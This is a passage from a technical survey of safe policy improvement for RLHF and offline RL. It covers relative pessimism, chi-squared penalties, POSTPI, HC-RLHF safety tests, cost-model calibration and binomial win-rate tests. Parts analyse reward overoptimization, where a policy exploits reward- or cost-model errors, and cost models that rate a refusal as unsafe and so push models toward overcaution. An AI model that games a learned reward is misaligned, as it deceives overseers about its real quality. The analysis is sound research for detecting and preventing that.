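The baseline is one of the policies under consideration, and its improvement over itself is zero whatever the reward function. The best available worst case is therefore at least zero. If $\mathcal R$ contains the ground-truth reward, then

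$$V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi_b)\;\ge\;\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big[V_r(\hat\pi)-V_r(\pi_b)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

The set fails to contain the ground-truth reward with probability at most $\delta$, so the search returns a policy worse than the baseline with probability at most $\delta$. The 2015 procedure gets the same guarantee from held-out data, but here the team needs no separate test and can use every label for the search. As with the linear bound, the team can also compare any number of policies without dividing $\delta$. If no policy has a positive worst-case improvement over the baseline, the search can keep the baseline, which is equivalent to returning "no solution found".

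*Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls this idea relative pessimism. Its guarantee covers improvement over the policy that generated the data. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extends the guarantee to any baseline that the algorithm can query, including one that the data don't cover. It gives the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. The data come from a policy that always goes left, while the baseline always goes right. A typical pessimistic method learns to go left because it only has data on that behaviour. The relative method must also account for a high reward at the right end, since the data don't rule it out. In that case going left would do worse than the baseline,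 so the method copies the baseline and goes right.

The argument fails if the set is invalid, and valid sets are mostly unattainable for large neural reward models. It also requires the algorithm to find the true minimum over $\mathcal R$ for the policy it returns. Any policy with a nonnegative worst case is safe, so the search over policies need not be thorough, but a poor search over reward functions can miss one under which the candidate is worse. In the linear case a formula gives the exact minimum, but with neural networks the algorithm has to approximate it by training an adversary.

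Cheng and colleagues tested such an approximation on simulated control tasks with recorded rewards. A weight sets how closely the adversary's value estimates must agree with the data. When the weight is zero, the algorithm doesn't use the rewards and trains the policy only to match the baseline, so a team can start there and raise the weight gradually. On one task, the learned policy beat the baseline for weights from 0.01 to 10, while a version without the baseline term did so only within a narrow range.

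The argument also works for win rates, without the Bradley–Terry model. The confidence set then contains functions that give the probability of preferring one response to another, and the chosen policy maximises the worst-case win rate against the baseline. The baseline wins exactly half the time against itself, so the chosen policy wins at least half the time if the set contains the true preference function. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a more ambitious aim, finding a policy that no other policy beats, can be impossible even when the data cover such a policy well. Improving on one predecessor is easier because the team knows the opponent in advance.

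### Pessimism without the baseline

Many pessimistic methods maximise worst-case performance, $\hat V(\pi)=\min_{r\in\mathcal R}V_r(\pi)$, without subtracting the baseline's. This can replace a good baseline with a worse policy. Suppose the baseline's true performance is 0.5 and the data bound it between 0.3 and 0.7, while a candidate's is 0.4, bounded between 0.35 and 0.45. The candidate has the better worst case, so the method adopts it and performance falls by 0.1. Relative pessimism would keep the baseline if some reward function in $\mathcal R$ gives the candidate 0.35 and the baseline 0.7.

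*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) derives what such a method does guarantee. If the set is valid, then for any comparison policy $\pi^\star$,

$$V(\pi^\star)-V(\hat\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^\star)-\hat V(\pi^\star),$$

because $V(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi^\star)$. With the baseline as $\pi^\star$, the permitted loss is the amount by which the method underestimates the baseline, which is 0.2 in the example. The loss is small if the data cover the baseline well, but the theorem doesn't bring it down to zero.

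This is still much better than maximising the estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a guarantee for plain maximisation has to allow for the largest error on any policy, whereas a pessimistic method only has to allow for the error on the policy it is compared with. Relative pessimism can offer a bound of this kind too. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that their method's shortfall against any other policy is at most of order

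$$\Big(\sqrt{c(\pi^\star)}+\sqrt{c(\pi_b)}\Big)\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is larger for policies that the data cover less well and $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of environment models considered. So given enough data, the method competes with the best well-covered policy, provided the data also cover the baseline. Its guarantee of being no worse than the baseline doesn't need that coverage.

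A common shortcut is to subtract an uncertainty penalty $\Gamma(x,y)$ from each response's learned reward and maximise $\mathbb E[\hat r-\Gamma]$. If the true reward is always within $\Gamma$ of the learned one, the chosen policy can still be worse than the baseline by up to $2\,\mathbb E_{\pi_b}[\Gamma]$, because the baseline's responses are penalised too. The linear lower bound on the improvement avoids this problem by penalising uncertainty about the *difference* between the two policies. Engineers who use an ensemble's spread as $\Gamma$ have no proof that it is a valid bound.

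### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the Kullback–Leibler penalty of standard RLHF did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A team can't tell which penalty weight $\beta$ to pick without knowing where the gold reward peaks.

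Huang and colleagues argue that this penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. That is why moving all probability to a one-in-a-million response cost only 1.4 in the earlier example. They add a second penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat r\big]-\beta D_{\chi^2}-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}},\qquad D_{\chi^2}=\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]-1\Big).$$

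The same change now incurs a penalty of about 50,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under the Kullback–Leibler penalty alone can make a response up to $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ times as likely as before. With both penalties, the best policy can make a response at most 11 times as likely.

One of their examples shows the effect. There are four kinds of response. The common one has a true reward of 0.5, one rare kind has 1, and the other two have 0. The labels happen to include neither of the rare kinds, so the reward model may swap their rewards. With $\beta=0.1$ the two penalties then give these policies:

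| Policy | Common | Rare and good | Rare and bad | Other | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 5% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Kullback–Leibler penalty only | 6% | under 0.1% | 94% | under 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Both penalties | 72% | 0.2% | 26% | 2% | 0.36 |

With both penalties, the policy improves on its predecessor even though the reward model is wrong about the rare responses.

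The chi-squared divergence works well because it tracks how a reward model's error grows as the policy moves. Let $s$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses, after removing any constant error for each prompt. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a candidate's estimated improvement is at most $s\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$. The maximiser's estimated improvement is at least $\beta D_{\chi^2}$, since otherwise the starting policy would score higher. Its true improvement is therefore at least

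$$\beta D_{\chi^2}-s\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}\;\ge\;-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $s=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the new policy can be worse than the old one by at most 0.05. The bound isn't zero because, near the starting policy, the possible error grows in proportion to the size of the move, while the penalty grows with the square of that size. The penalty can therefore fail to prevent small moves in a bad direction.

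Their practical algorithm, χPO, needs no separate reward model. It changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and a suitable $\beta$, its shortfall against a comparison policy is at most of order

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^\star\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

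Here rewards run from 0 to $R$, $V_{\max}$ limits the reward gaps that the policies imply, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies considered, and $C^\star=1+2D_{\chi^2}$ for the comparison policy. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry labels on pairs drawn from the starting policy, and a policy class that contains the optimum of the penalised objective. For the starting policy, $C^\star=1$, so Huang and colleagues can describe the result as "never much worse" than its predecessor. The loss that the bound allows can still be large. With $R=4$ and $V_{\max}=8$, the expression falls below the full reward range only when $n$ exceeds about 35 million times $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$, and this figure leaves out an unstated constant.

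The experiments are more encouraging. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarise posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with those of a fixed baseline. The table gives average win rates over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
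| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods are indistinguishable at the usual setting, shown in the first row. A bad choice of settings does far less damage with χPO, but performance can still decline. Longer training at $\beta=0.05$ lowered χPO's win rate from 56.5% to 48.0%.

### Imitation as a form of pessimism

Another approach adds a supervised loss, which trains the policy to imitate given responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive it from a worst-case objective:

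$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big]+L(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the new policy, $y_0$ comes from a comparison policy, and $L(r)$ measures how badly the reward function $r$ fits the labels. The objective penalizes a poor fit instead of restricting $r$ to a confidence set. The weight $\eta$ sets how much an unfavourable reward function counts relative to a well-fitting one.

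If the comparison policy is the baseline and also the starting policy, the argument for relative pessimism carries over with a small loss. The baseline scores $\min_r L(r)$, so the chosen policy scores at least that much. Evaluating the chosen policy at the ground-truth reward $r^*$ then gives

$$V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi_b)\;\ge\;-\frac{L(r^*)-\min_r L(r)}{\eta}.$$

The best-fitting reward function always fits the labels at least as well as the true one, so this bound is usually slightly negative. If the difference in average loss is 0.0001 and $\eta=0.005$, the new policy can be worse by at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues' own theorem bounds how far the new policy can fall short of any other policy. That bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the square of a coverage coefficient. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reward class contains the true reward.

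To get a usable algorithm, they swap the maximum and the minimum. For a fixed reward function, the best policy then has a known formula, and substituting it turns the objective into the DPO loss plus an imitation loss, $\eta\beta\,\mathbb E[-\log\pi(y_0\mid x)]$. In their toy example, responses *a*, *b* and *c* have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only label prefers *a* to *b*. DPO drives the probability of *b* to zero but doesn't determine how the rest is split between *a* and *c*, so the learned policy may give *c* half the time. Its average reward would then be 0.5, compared with 0.675 for the starting policy. Adding the imitation loss on preferred responses moves all the probability to *a*.

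The swap is valid only if the set of reward functions is convex or nearly so. Huang and colleagues say this condition does not hold in practice for large language models, and they prove that without it the combined loss can fail to give the coverage guarantee. The two results are compatible, but the theorem doesn't apply to the algorithm people would run on a language model.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues imitated the preferred responses in the data set, not the predecessor's responses, so even the idealised argument would apply to a different baseline. With GPT-4 judging responses to 150 test prompts, the method beat plain DPO 56% of the time for one model with about 7 billion parameters and 54% for another. The standard error is about 4 points, so neither result clearly differs from a tie. Both methods easily beat the starting model (79% and 77% for the first model), so these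 tests had little overall regression to prevent. The new method also scored higher than DPO on two public chat benchmarks. On one of them, its length-adjusted win rate was 0.15 to 2.1 percentage points higher.

### Mixing the candidate with the baseline

A team can also use the candidate for a random share $\alpha$ of prompts and the baseline for the rest. When each prompt gets a single response,

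$$V(\pi_{\mathrm{mix}})-V(\pi_b)=\alpha\,\big[V(\pi_c)-V(\pi_b)\big].$$

Mixing reduces the size of a loss but not its probability. If a candidate is worse than the baseline, a mixture with $\alpha=0.01$ is also worse, so mixing can't help it pass a test of "no worse". It can help if the team tolerates a small loss. Candidate B in the citations example had an estimated improvement of 0.40 and a lower bound of −0.10. With a tolerance of 0.02, the team could use B for 20% of prompts, for an estimated gain of 0.08. In tasks with many steps, the equation still holds if the choice between policies is made once per run. Choosing again at every step can lead to situations that neither policy would reach alone, so Kakade and Langford needed a more careful analysis for their mixtures.

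Mixing two candidates can raise the lower bound on improvement above what either achieves alone. Candidate A, which is more direct than the baseline, has a lower bound of 0.24. Using A for 96% of prompts and B for the other 4% raises the bound to 0.243, even though B's own bound is negative. The small share of B adds more to the estimated improvement than to the uncertainty, because the uncertainties about directness and citations combine to less than their sum. Above about 4%, using more of B lowers the bound because the uncertainty grows faster than the estimated improvement.

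### Improvements that a cautious search misses

The features that make these methods safe also make them miss good policies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered behaviour even if that behaviour's true value might be high. The chi-squared penalty limits rare good responses as strictly as rare bad ones. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a response that the starting policy gives 0.1% of the time can't rise above 1.1%, however good it is. A model that occasionally solves a hard problem is therefore unlikely to learn to solve it regularly in one round of training.

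Penalties that ignore the reward have a similar drawback. Cheng and colleagues say that methods that only keep a policy close to the data are robust but often more conservative, which limits their performance. A search that uses the reward can make a large change where the labels support it and stay close to the baseline elsewhere.

In the Bayesian REX experiments on Breakout, a search that maximised the 5% quantile would have rejected the best policy in favour of one that scored about a tenth as much. Two more ranked games corrected the quantile, so the problem was too few labels on the new policy's behaviour.

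## Two complete algorithms and their experimental results

POSTPI (Tse et al., 2025) and HC-RLHF (Chittepu et al., 2025) each combine a search with a safety test for preference data. Thomas and Niekum worked on both. POSTPI's guarantee applies to the ground-truth reward, while HC-RLHF's applies to the scores of a model fitted to labels.

### POSTPI

POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement) works from a preference dataset and lets the user pick any initial policy as the baseline. Tse and colleagues support its guarantee with theory and with experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks. They report that in these experiments POSTPI reliably keeps the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline at or below $\delta$.

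A simulator is well suited to checking such a claim because it has its own reward function. An experimenter can run each returned policy, compute its true performance, and count how often it falls below the initial policy's. Nobody can do this for a chatbot, because no formula gives the true value of an answer.

A guarantee about a reward that the algorithm never observes has to rest on an assumption about how people choose. Suppose raters always pick the longer of two answers. Their labels are the same whether longer answers are better or are worse but impress the raters. A candidate that differs from the initial policy only by writing longer answers is an improvement in the first case and a step backward in the second. A procedure that sees only the labels returns this candidate with the same probability in both cases. To be valid in the second case, the procedure must keep that probability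 at or below $\delta$, so it would almost never return the candidate in the first case either, even though the candidate is better there.

The same argument applies to any two explanations of the labels that rank the candidate and the initial policy differently. A procedure can return improvements frequently only if its assumptions rule out one of the explanations or the labels cover the candidate's behaviour well enough to distinguish between them. The Bradley–Terry model rules out the length bias by assuming that labels reflect the ground-truth reward. Success in a simulator is therefore good evidence that the statistical method works when its assumptions hold, but much weaker evidence that human raters satisfy those assumptions.

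### How HC-RLHF trains its candidate

HC-RLHF builds on Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and colleagues for training language models. Both methods use two sets of preference labels, one showing which response is more helpful and the other showing which is more harmful. They fit a reward model to the first set and a cost model $C$ to the second. Safe RLHF then maximises the average learned reward while keeping the average learned cost at or below zero and the policy close to its starting point. It gives no bound on how often the trained model will exceed the cost limit.

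HC-RLHF replaces the cost limit with a stricter one during training:

$$\hat\mu + K(\delta)\,\hat s \;\le\; \tau,$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat s$ are the average and standard deviation of the learned costs of sampled responses, and $\tau$ is the limit that the user has chosen, zero or lower. The multiplier is

$$K(\delta)=4\,h(B)+2\,h(n_s),\qquad h(n)=\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $B$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of samples in each training batch and in the safety test, and the numerator of $h$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of Student's $t$ distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The first term allows for the noise in each batch, and the second is twice the margin that the safety test will require. The extra inflation is there because a search that tries many policies will find some that look safe by luck. Chittepu and colleagues found that the weights 4 and 2 gave a good balance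 between safety and helpfulness.

For example, with $\delta=0.1$, batches of 64 and a test on 4,000 prompts, the first term is about 0.65 and the second about 0.04, so $K(\delta)\approx0.69$. If the costs have a standard deviation of 5 and the limit is zero, training has to bring the average cost down to about −3.4, but the safety test requires only about −0.10. The training target is about 34 times as far below the limit as the test requires. More test prompts would hardly change this, because the batch size determines the larger term.

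To enforce the constraint, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty has a weight $\lambda$ that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy satisfies it. For a response with cost $C$, the derivation in the HC-RLHF paper amounts to a penalty of

$$\lambda\left[C+\frac{K(\delta)}{2s}(C-\mu)^2\right]$$

plus a constant, with running estimates in place of the true average $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The algorithm generates two responses per prompt and judges each against the other, which makes the updates less noisy.

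The squared term also penalizes unusually harmless responses, because they increase the spread of costs just as unusually harmful ones do. With $K(\delta)=0.69$, once a response's cost is more than 1.45 standard deviations below average, making it even less harmful increases its penalty. The guarantee doesn't depend on this effect, but it favors uniformly acceptable answers over a mixture of very safe and slightly unsafe ones.

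### The safety test and its theorem

The safety test uses prompts that played no part in training the candidate, for the same reason that Thomas and colleagues reserved test runs in 2015. The candidate answers each prompt, the cost model scores the answers, and Student's $t$ gives an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

$$U=\bar C+\frac{s_C}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}.$$

Here $\bar C$ and $s_C$ are the average and standard deviation of the $m$ scores. HC-RLHF returns the candidate if $U\le\tau$ and "no solution found" otherwise.

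The theorem is the Seldonian guarantee with $g(\pi)=\mathbb E[C(x,y)]-\tau$. Its proof assumes that the average of the test scores is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for thousands of prompts unless a few extreme scores dominate. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that avoids this assumption but requires known limits on the scores. A typical cost model can output any real number, so an engineer would first have to restrict its output to a fixed range. The cost model must also be fitted without the test prompts, since its scores on prompts it has seen may not be typical.

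The algorithm as printed compares the bound on the raw costs with zero, without subtracting $\tau$. This makes no difference when $\tau=0$, but when $\tau=-12$, a candidate with an average cost of −1 could pass despite exceeding the limit. Anyone who implements the method with a negative $\tau$ should therefore subtract it from each cost first.

Chittepu and colleagues also state that the guarantee requires prompts in use to come from the same distribution as those in training. They note that harmful requests may become more common, or users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Suppose a model's answers have an average cost of 6 on harmful requests and −1 on everything else. If 5% of requests are harmful, the overall average is −0.65, which is within a limit of zero. If the share rises to 15%, the average is 0.05, and the same model exceeds the limit.

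### Win rates against Safe RLHF

For the experiments, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses. They then fitted a reward model and a cost model to a public dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and used these two models to train with both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF.

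GPT-4 then compared the two Llama models' answers to two sets of prompts. One set came from the Safe RLHF project and covered eight kinds of harm, such as crime, insults and privacy violations. The other was a random sample of 100 unseen test prompts.

| Prompts and criterion | HC-RLHF wins | Ties | Safe RLHF wins | HC-RLHF's win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds of harm, overall quality | 27.7% | 55.4% | 16.9% | 55.4% |
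| Test sample, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% | 62.5% |
| Test sample, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% | 58.5% |

Only the helpfulness result is clearly more than chance. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one in harmlessness would occur about 6% of the time. The percentages in the first row fit 23 wins, 46 ties and 14 losses on 83 prompts, and a difference that large would occur about 19% of the time. Both methods did much better against the fine-tuned starting model. On harmlessness, HC-RLHF won 85% of these comparisons and lost 7%, while Safe RLHF won 77% and lost 6%.

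HC-RLHF also scored better than Safe RLHF on the learned reward model. When the cost model rated both answers safe, HC-RLHF's answer had the higher reward in 70.2% of comparisons for Llama and 92.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. This is surprising because HC-RLHF trains under a stricter constraint. Every policy that satisfies its constraint also satisfies Safe RLHF's, so perfect optimisation couldn't give it a higher average on the training objective they share. A higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher average, but 92% suggests that one training run went better than the other. The difference may come from the optimiser, the settings or luck, so it shouldn't be attributed to the statistical guarantee.

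The harmlessness results have a more direct explanation, which is that HC-RLHF trains the model toward a cost well below the limit, while Safe RLHF trains it toward the limit itself. Comparing HC-RLHF with a Safe RLHF model trained to a lower limit, such as −3.4 in the example above, would show whether the form of HC-RLHF's constraint has any benefit beyond that of a simple safety margin.

### Thirty trials without a failure

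To test the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with $\tau=0$ and $\delta=0.1$. For each trial, they drew a dataset of 1,000 samples by resampling from a larger one, then scored the returned model on a large held-out dataset. None of the 30 models exceeded the limit.

Zero failures in 30 independent trials gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of

$$1-0.05^{1/30}\approx 9.5\%,$$

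which is only just below the permitted 10%. With 28 trials it would have been above 10%. The trials weren't fully independent either, because datasets resampled from the same source share some of their samples. If that source happened to be favourable, all 30 trials benefited.

All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, as one would expect if training reaches a target far below the limit. The experiment shows that the search produced models with a low learned cost, but it does not show how reliably the test rejects bad candidates. Measuring that would require running the test on models whose average cost is slightly above the limit and counting how many pass.

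A second experiment varied the limit. The team trained Llama3.2-3B on 72,000 samples with each method, reserved 4,000 for HC-RLHF's safety test, and checked the resulting models on a large held-out dataset.

| Limit $\tau$ | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF within the limit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF within the limit? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each entry is the outcome of a single trial, which Chittepu and colleagues say isn't enough to establish Safe RLHF's failure rate. The same is true for HC-RLHF. The table also doesn't show how far Safe RLHF missed the two strictest limits. A method that targets the limit itself can easily end up slightly above it, and a miss of 0.01 would count the same here as a miss of 5.

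The HC-RLHF paper argues that users of Safe RLHF can't know in advance whether it will meet a given limit with a given amount of data, whereas HC-RLHF's guarantee holds for any limit and any amount of data. This is true under the theorem's assumptions, because HC-RLHF is allowed to return no model. A Safe RLHF user could get the same protection by adding the safety test at the end and discarding models that fail it, since HC-RLHF's new training constraint only makes models more likely to pass.

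### Whose errors δ covers

In both experiments, the cost model that guided training was also used to judge whether the finished model was safe. This is consistent with the theorem, since $g$ is defined in terms of the learned cost model. But it means the 30 trials can reveal only errors in the statistics. If the cost model scores a certain kind of harmful answer as harmless, it does so in training, in the safety test and in the final count, and the reported failure rate stays at zero.

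The two algorithms also differ in which data they treat as random. POSTPI starts from a preference dataset, so its $\delta$ has to cover the risk of an unlucky set of labels. HC-RLHF defines its data as prompts and treats the cost model as given, so its $\delta$ covers the risk that the test prompts happened to be easy ones. It doesn't account for the fact that labels from other raters would have produced a different cost model.

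Training can make the cost model's errors worse, as Lukas warns for reward models. HC-RLHF maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on learned cost, so it favours answers that are both helpful and harmful if the cost model mistakenly gives them a low cost. Using new prompts in the safety test doesn't help, because the cost model makes the same mistake on the answers to those prompts.

It is hard to know how large such errors are in practice without a second judge. GPT-4 could have been one, but in the HC-RLHF experiments it made only relative judgements. These are fairly good evidence that training made the Llama model less harmful than its starting point, but they cannot show whether its average harm is below a particular limit.

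### An absolute limit without a fixed zero

A more basic problem with the limit is that Chittepu and colleagues fit the cost model to comparisons alone, which do not determine the overall level of the costs. The model would fit the labels equally well with 5 added to every cost, but a policy with an average cost of −3 would then average 2 and fail the test.

A fitted network's random starting parameters and the details of its training still determine where its zero falls. If the network starts with scores near zero, and each comparison pushes one response's score up and the other's down by similar amounts, zero may end up near the average cost of the responses in the training data. A limit of $\tau=0$ would then mean roughly "no more harmful than a typical response in the dataset", and that response could be quite harmful, because the dataset was assembled to teach a model what harm is.

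Safe RLHF has some protection against this, because its cost model also learns from labels marking each response as safe or unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues left out the corresponding terms of the training objective, which they describe as artificially inflating the costs of harmful responses and deflating those of harmless ones. The objection is reasonable, since the terms distort the gaps between costs, but they also tie a cost of zero to the labellers' judgements of safety, and HC-RLHF has no replacement for them. The Safe RLHF models in the HC-RLHF experiments used the same simplified cost model, so those comparisons didn't test the original Safe RLHF.

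Even with safety labels, a cost of zero can fail to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* points out that $k$ responses to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels, so the comparisons can dominate the fit. Suppose the comparisons establish that four safe responses have the same cost and that a fifth, unsafe response has a cost 0.2 higher. If these gaps are fixed, the safety labels can only shift all five costs together. Under the usual logistic loss, the best shift puts the safe responses at about −1.4 and the unsafe one at about −1.2, so the unsafe response counts as safe. With four unsafe responses and one safe one, the safe response gets a cost of about +1.2 and counts as unsafe.

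*Certifiable Safe RLHF* emphasises the reverse error, in which a safe answer is rated unsafe, and gives examples from Safe RLHF's cost model. In one, the answer refuses to help someone get into government databases and warns that social engineering is "dangerous and unethical". The cost model rated it unsafe, apparently because of the vocabulary. Such errors make a model overcautious. The paper also warns that the cost model can miss a harmful answer that doesn't contain the words it reacts to, and this error matters more for a guarantee about harm.

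Its own cost model is a classifier that the team trained on responses labelled safe or unsafe, rather than on comparisons. Any content that could assist misuse counted as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. The meaning of the limit therefore comes from a written rule rather than from how training happened to turn out. The classifier agreed with human safety judgements about 92% of the time. That is useful for training, but a test that finds 1% of responses unsafe doesn't mean much when the classifier and people disagree on about 8% of them.

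The word "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem about training. If the penalty weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward, the best policy under the penalised objective exceeds the cost limit by at most $\epsilon$. When rewards can be negative as well as positive, the argument seems to work only with a weight twice as large. The theorem has no failure probability because it assumes that training finds the exact optimum for the whole distribution of prompts. It also applies to the learned cost, so it doesn't close the gap that HC-RLHF leaves open.

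### When the zero is right and the average is wrong

Li and colleagues' objection, drawn from simulated control, would remain even if the zero were in the right place. A cost model can rank every behaviour correctly and still underestimate the average cost, and the limit applies to that average.

For example, suppose nine responses in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 4. The average is −0.5, which is within a safety limit of zero. If the tenth response has a cost of 20 instead, the average is 1.1, which exceeds the limit. Under Bradley–Terry, raters comparing the tenth response with an ordinary one would call it more harmful 99.3% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. Even in the first case, there is about a 51% chance that raters would pick the tenth response in all of 100 such comparisons. The labels would then match those from the second case.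 A cost model fitted to them could put the policy on either side of the limit, and even a tight confidence bound on the average learned cost wouldn't reflect that uncertainty.

Limits such as −9 and −12 in the threshold experiment are doubtful for the same reason. If two responses differ in cost by 12, annotators should judge the lower-cost one more harmful in only about one comparison in 163,000. Hardly any dataset could measure such a gap directly, so the cost model must infer it by adding up smaller gaps or by extrapolating. HC-RLHF's success at −12 is evidence that it can reach a demanding score, but it's hard to say what that score means in terms of harm.

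Li and colleagues respond by changing how they fit the cost model and by collecting more labels. They first train the cost model on existing labels, then keep updating it as the policy learns so that it accounts for the policy's new behaviour. A team could do the same in HC-RLHF if it finished updating the cost model before the safety test and kept the test prompts separate.

### Testing against the predecessor instead

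A small change to HC-RLHF would remove the dependence on an arbitrary zero. For each test prompt, let the candidate produce a response $y$ and the predecessor a response $y_b$, and apply the $t$-test to the differences

$$C(x,y)-C(x,y_b).$$

The unknown constant for each prompt cancels, as it does in the reward comparison. If the upper bound on the average difference is at most zero, the team can conclude that the candidate's average learned cost is no higher than the predecessor's. The test requires a second response to each prompt but no new labels. The team no longer has to assume that "no solution found" is a safe outcome.

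This no longer shows that harm is below an absolute limit, so it's suitable only if the predecessor's level of harm is acceptable. It still relies on the cost model for the size of each difference. The team could fit a second cost model to labels it didn't use in training and use that model for the test. The candidate's training couldn't have exploited chance errors in the second model, but both models would still share any blind spots the raters have.

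## Testing the candidate with new human comparisons

HC-RLHF's safety test scores responses with a learned model, so the model's errors affect the result. A team can avoid this by having people compare the candidate's responses with the baseline's. These comparisons give a bound on the candidate's win rate that requires neither a reward model nor the Bradley–Terry assumption, though a candidate can win most comparisons and still have lower expected reward than the baseline.

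### The head-to-head test

The team first freezes the candidate, including its instructions and sampling settings, and fixes the number of comparisons. It then draws new prompts at random from those it expects the policy to receive in use, excluding any used in training. For each prompt, it samples one response from the candidate and one from the baseline. A rater sees the two in random order, without knowing which policy produced which, and picks the better one. The team computes a $1-\delta$ lower confidence bound on the candidate's win rate and adopts the candidate if the bound is at least one half. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline.

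Shuffling the order of the two responses matters because raters may favour one position. Suppose they pick the first response 55% of the time when both are equally good. A candidate whose response was always shown first would then win 55% of comparisons against a copy of itself. With random ordering, it would win 55% of the time when shown first and 45% when shown second, which averages to 50%.

The argument behind the 2015 procedure applies unchanged, because the team fixes the candidate before anyone labels the test pairs. Exploiting errors in the reward model does not help a candidate in this test unless the raters make the same errors.

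Suppose the candidate wins 545 of 1,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt and with no ties. Hoeffding's inequality at $\delta=0.05$ gives

$$0.545-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.506,$$

so the candidate passes. At $\delta=0.01$ the bound is 0.497 and the candidate fails. The team therefore has to choose $\delta$ before it sees the labels.

### Tighter bounds from the same labels

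Hoeffding's inequality allows for any outcomes between 0 and 1, and this makes it loose for plain wins and losses. The number of wins in independent comparisons follows a binomial distribution, so the team can compute an exact bound instead. It is the win rate $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=545}^{1000}\binom{1000}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{1000-j}=\delta.$$

In words, it is the win rate at which a candidate would win 545 or more comparisons with probability exactly $\delta$.

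| Lower bound for 545 wins in 1,000 | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| Exact binomial | 51.9% | 50.8% |
| Normal approximation | 51.9% | 50.8% |
| Variance-based inequality | 49.4% | 48.1% |

The candidate passes at both levels under the exact bound. A candidate with a true win rate of one half would do this well in only about one test in 400.

The last row uses the inequality that Thomas and colleagues derived for reweighted returns, with the cap set to 1. The bound is loose here because wins and losses near 50% have almost the maximum variance for outcomes between 0 and 1. It becomes useful when most comparisons are ties. If 700 of the 1,000 were ties and the win rate were still 54.5%, it would give 51.3% at $\delta=0.05$, while Hoeffding's bound would stay at 50.6%.

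When the threshold is exactly one half, a better way to handle ties is to drop them and apply the binomial test to the remaining comparisons. This works because, with ties counted as half a win, the win rate exceeds one half exactly when wins are more likely than losses. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons produce 345 wins, 400 ties and 255 losses, again a win rate of 54.5%. A candidate no better than the baseline would win 345 or more of the 600 decided comparisons only about 0.01% of the time. This method doesn't work if the team tolerates a small loss, because the threshold is then below one half.

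### Several labels on one prompt

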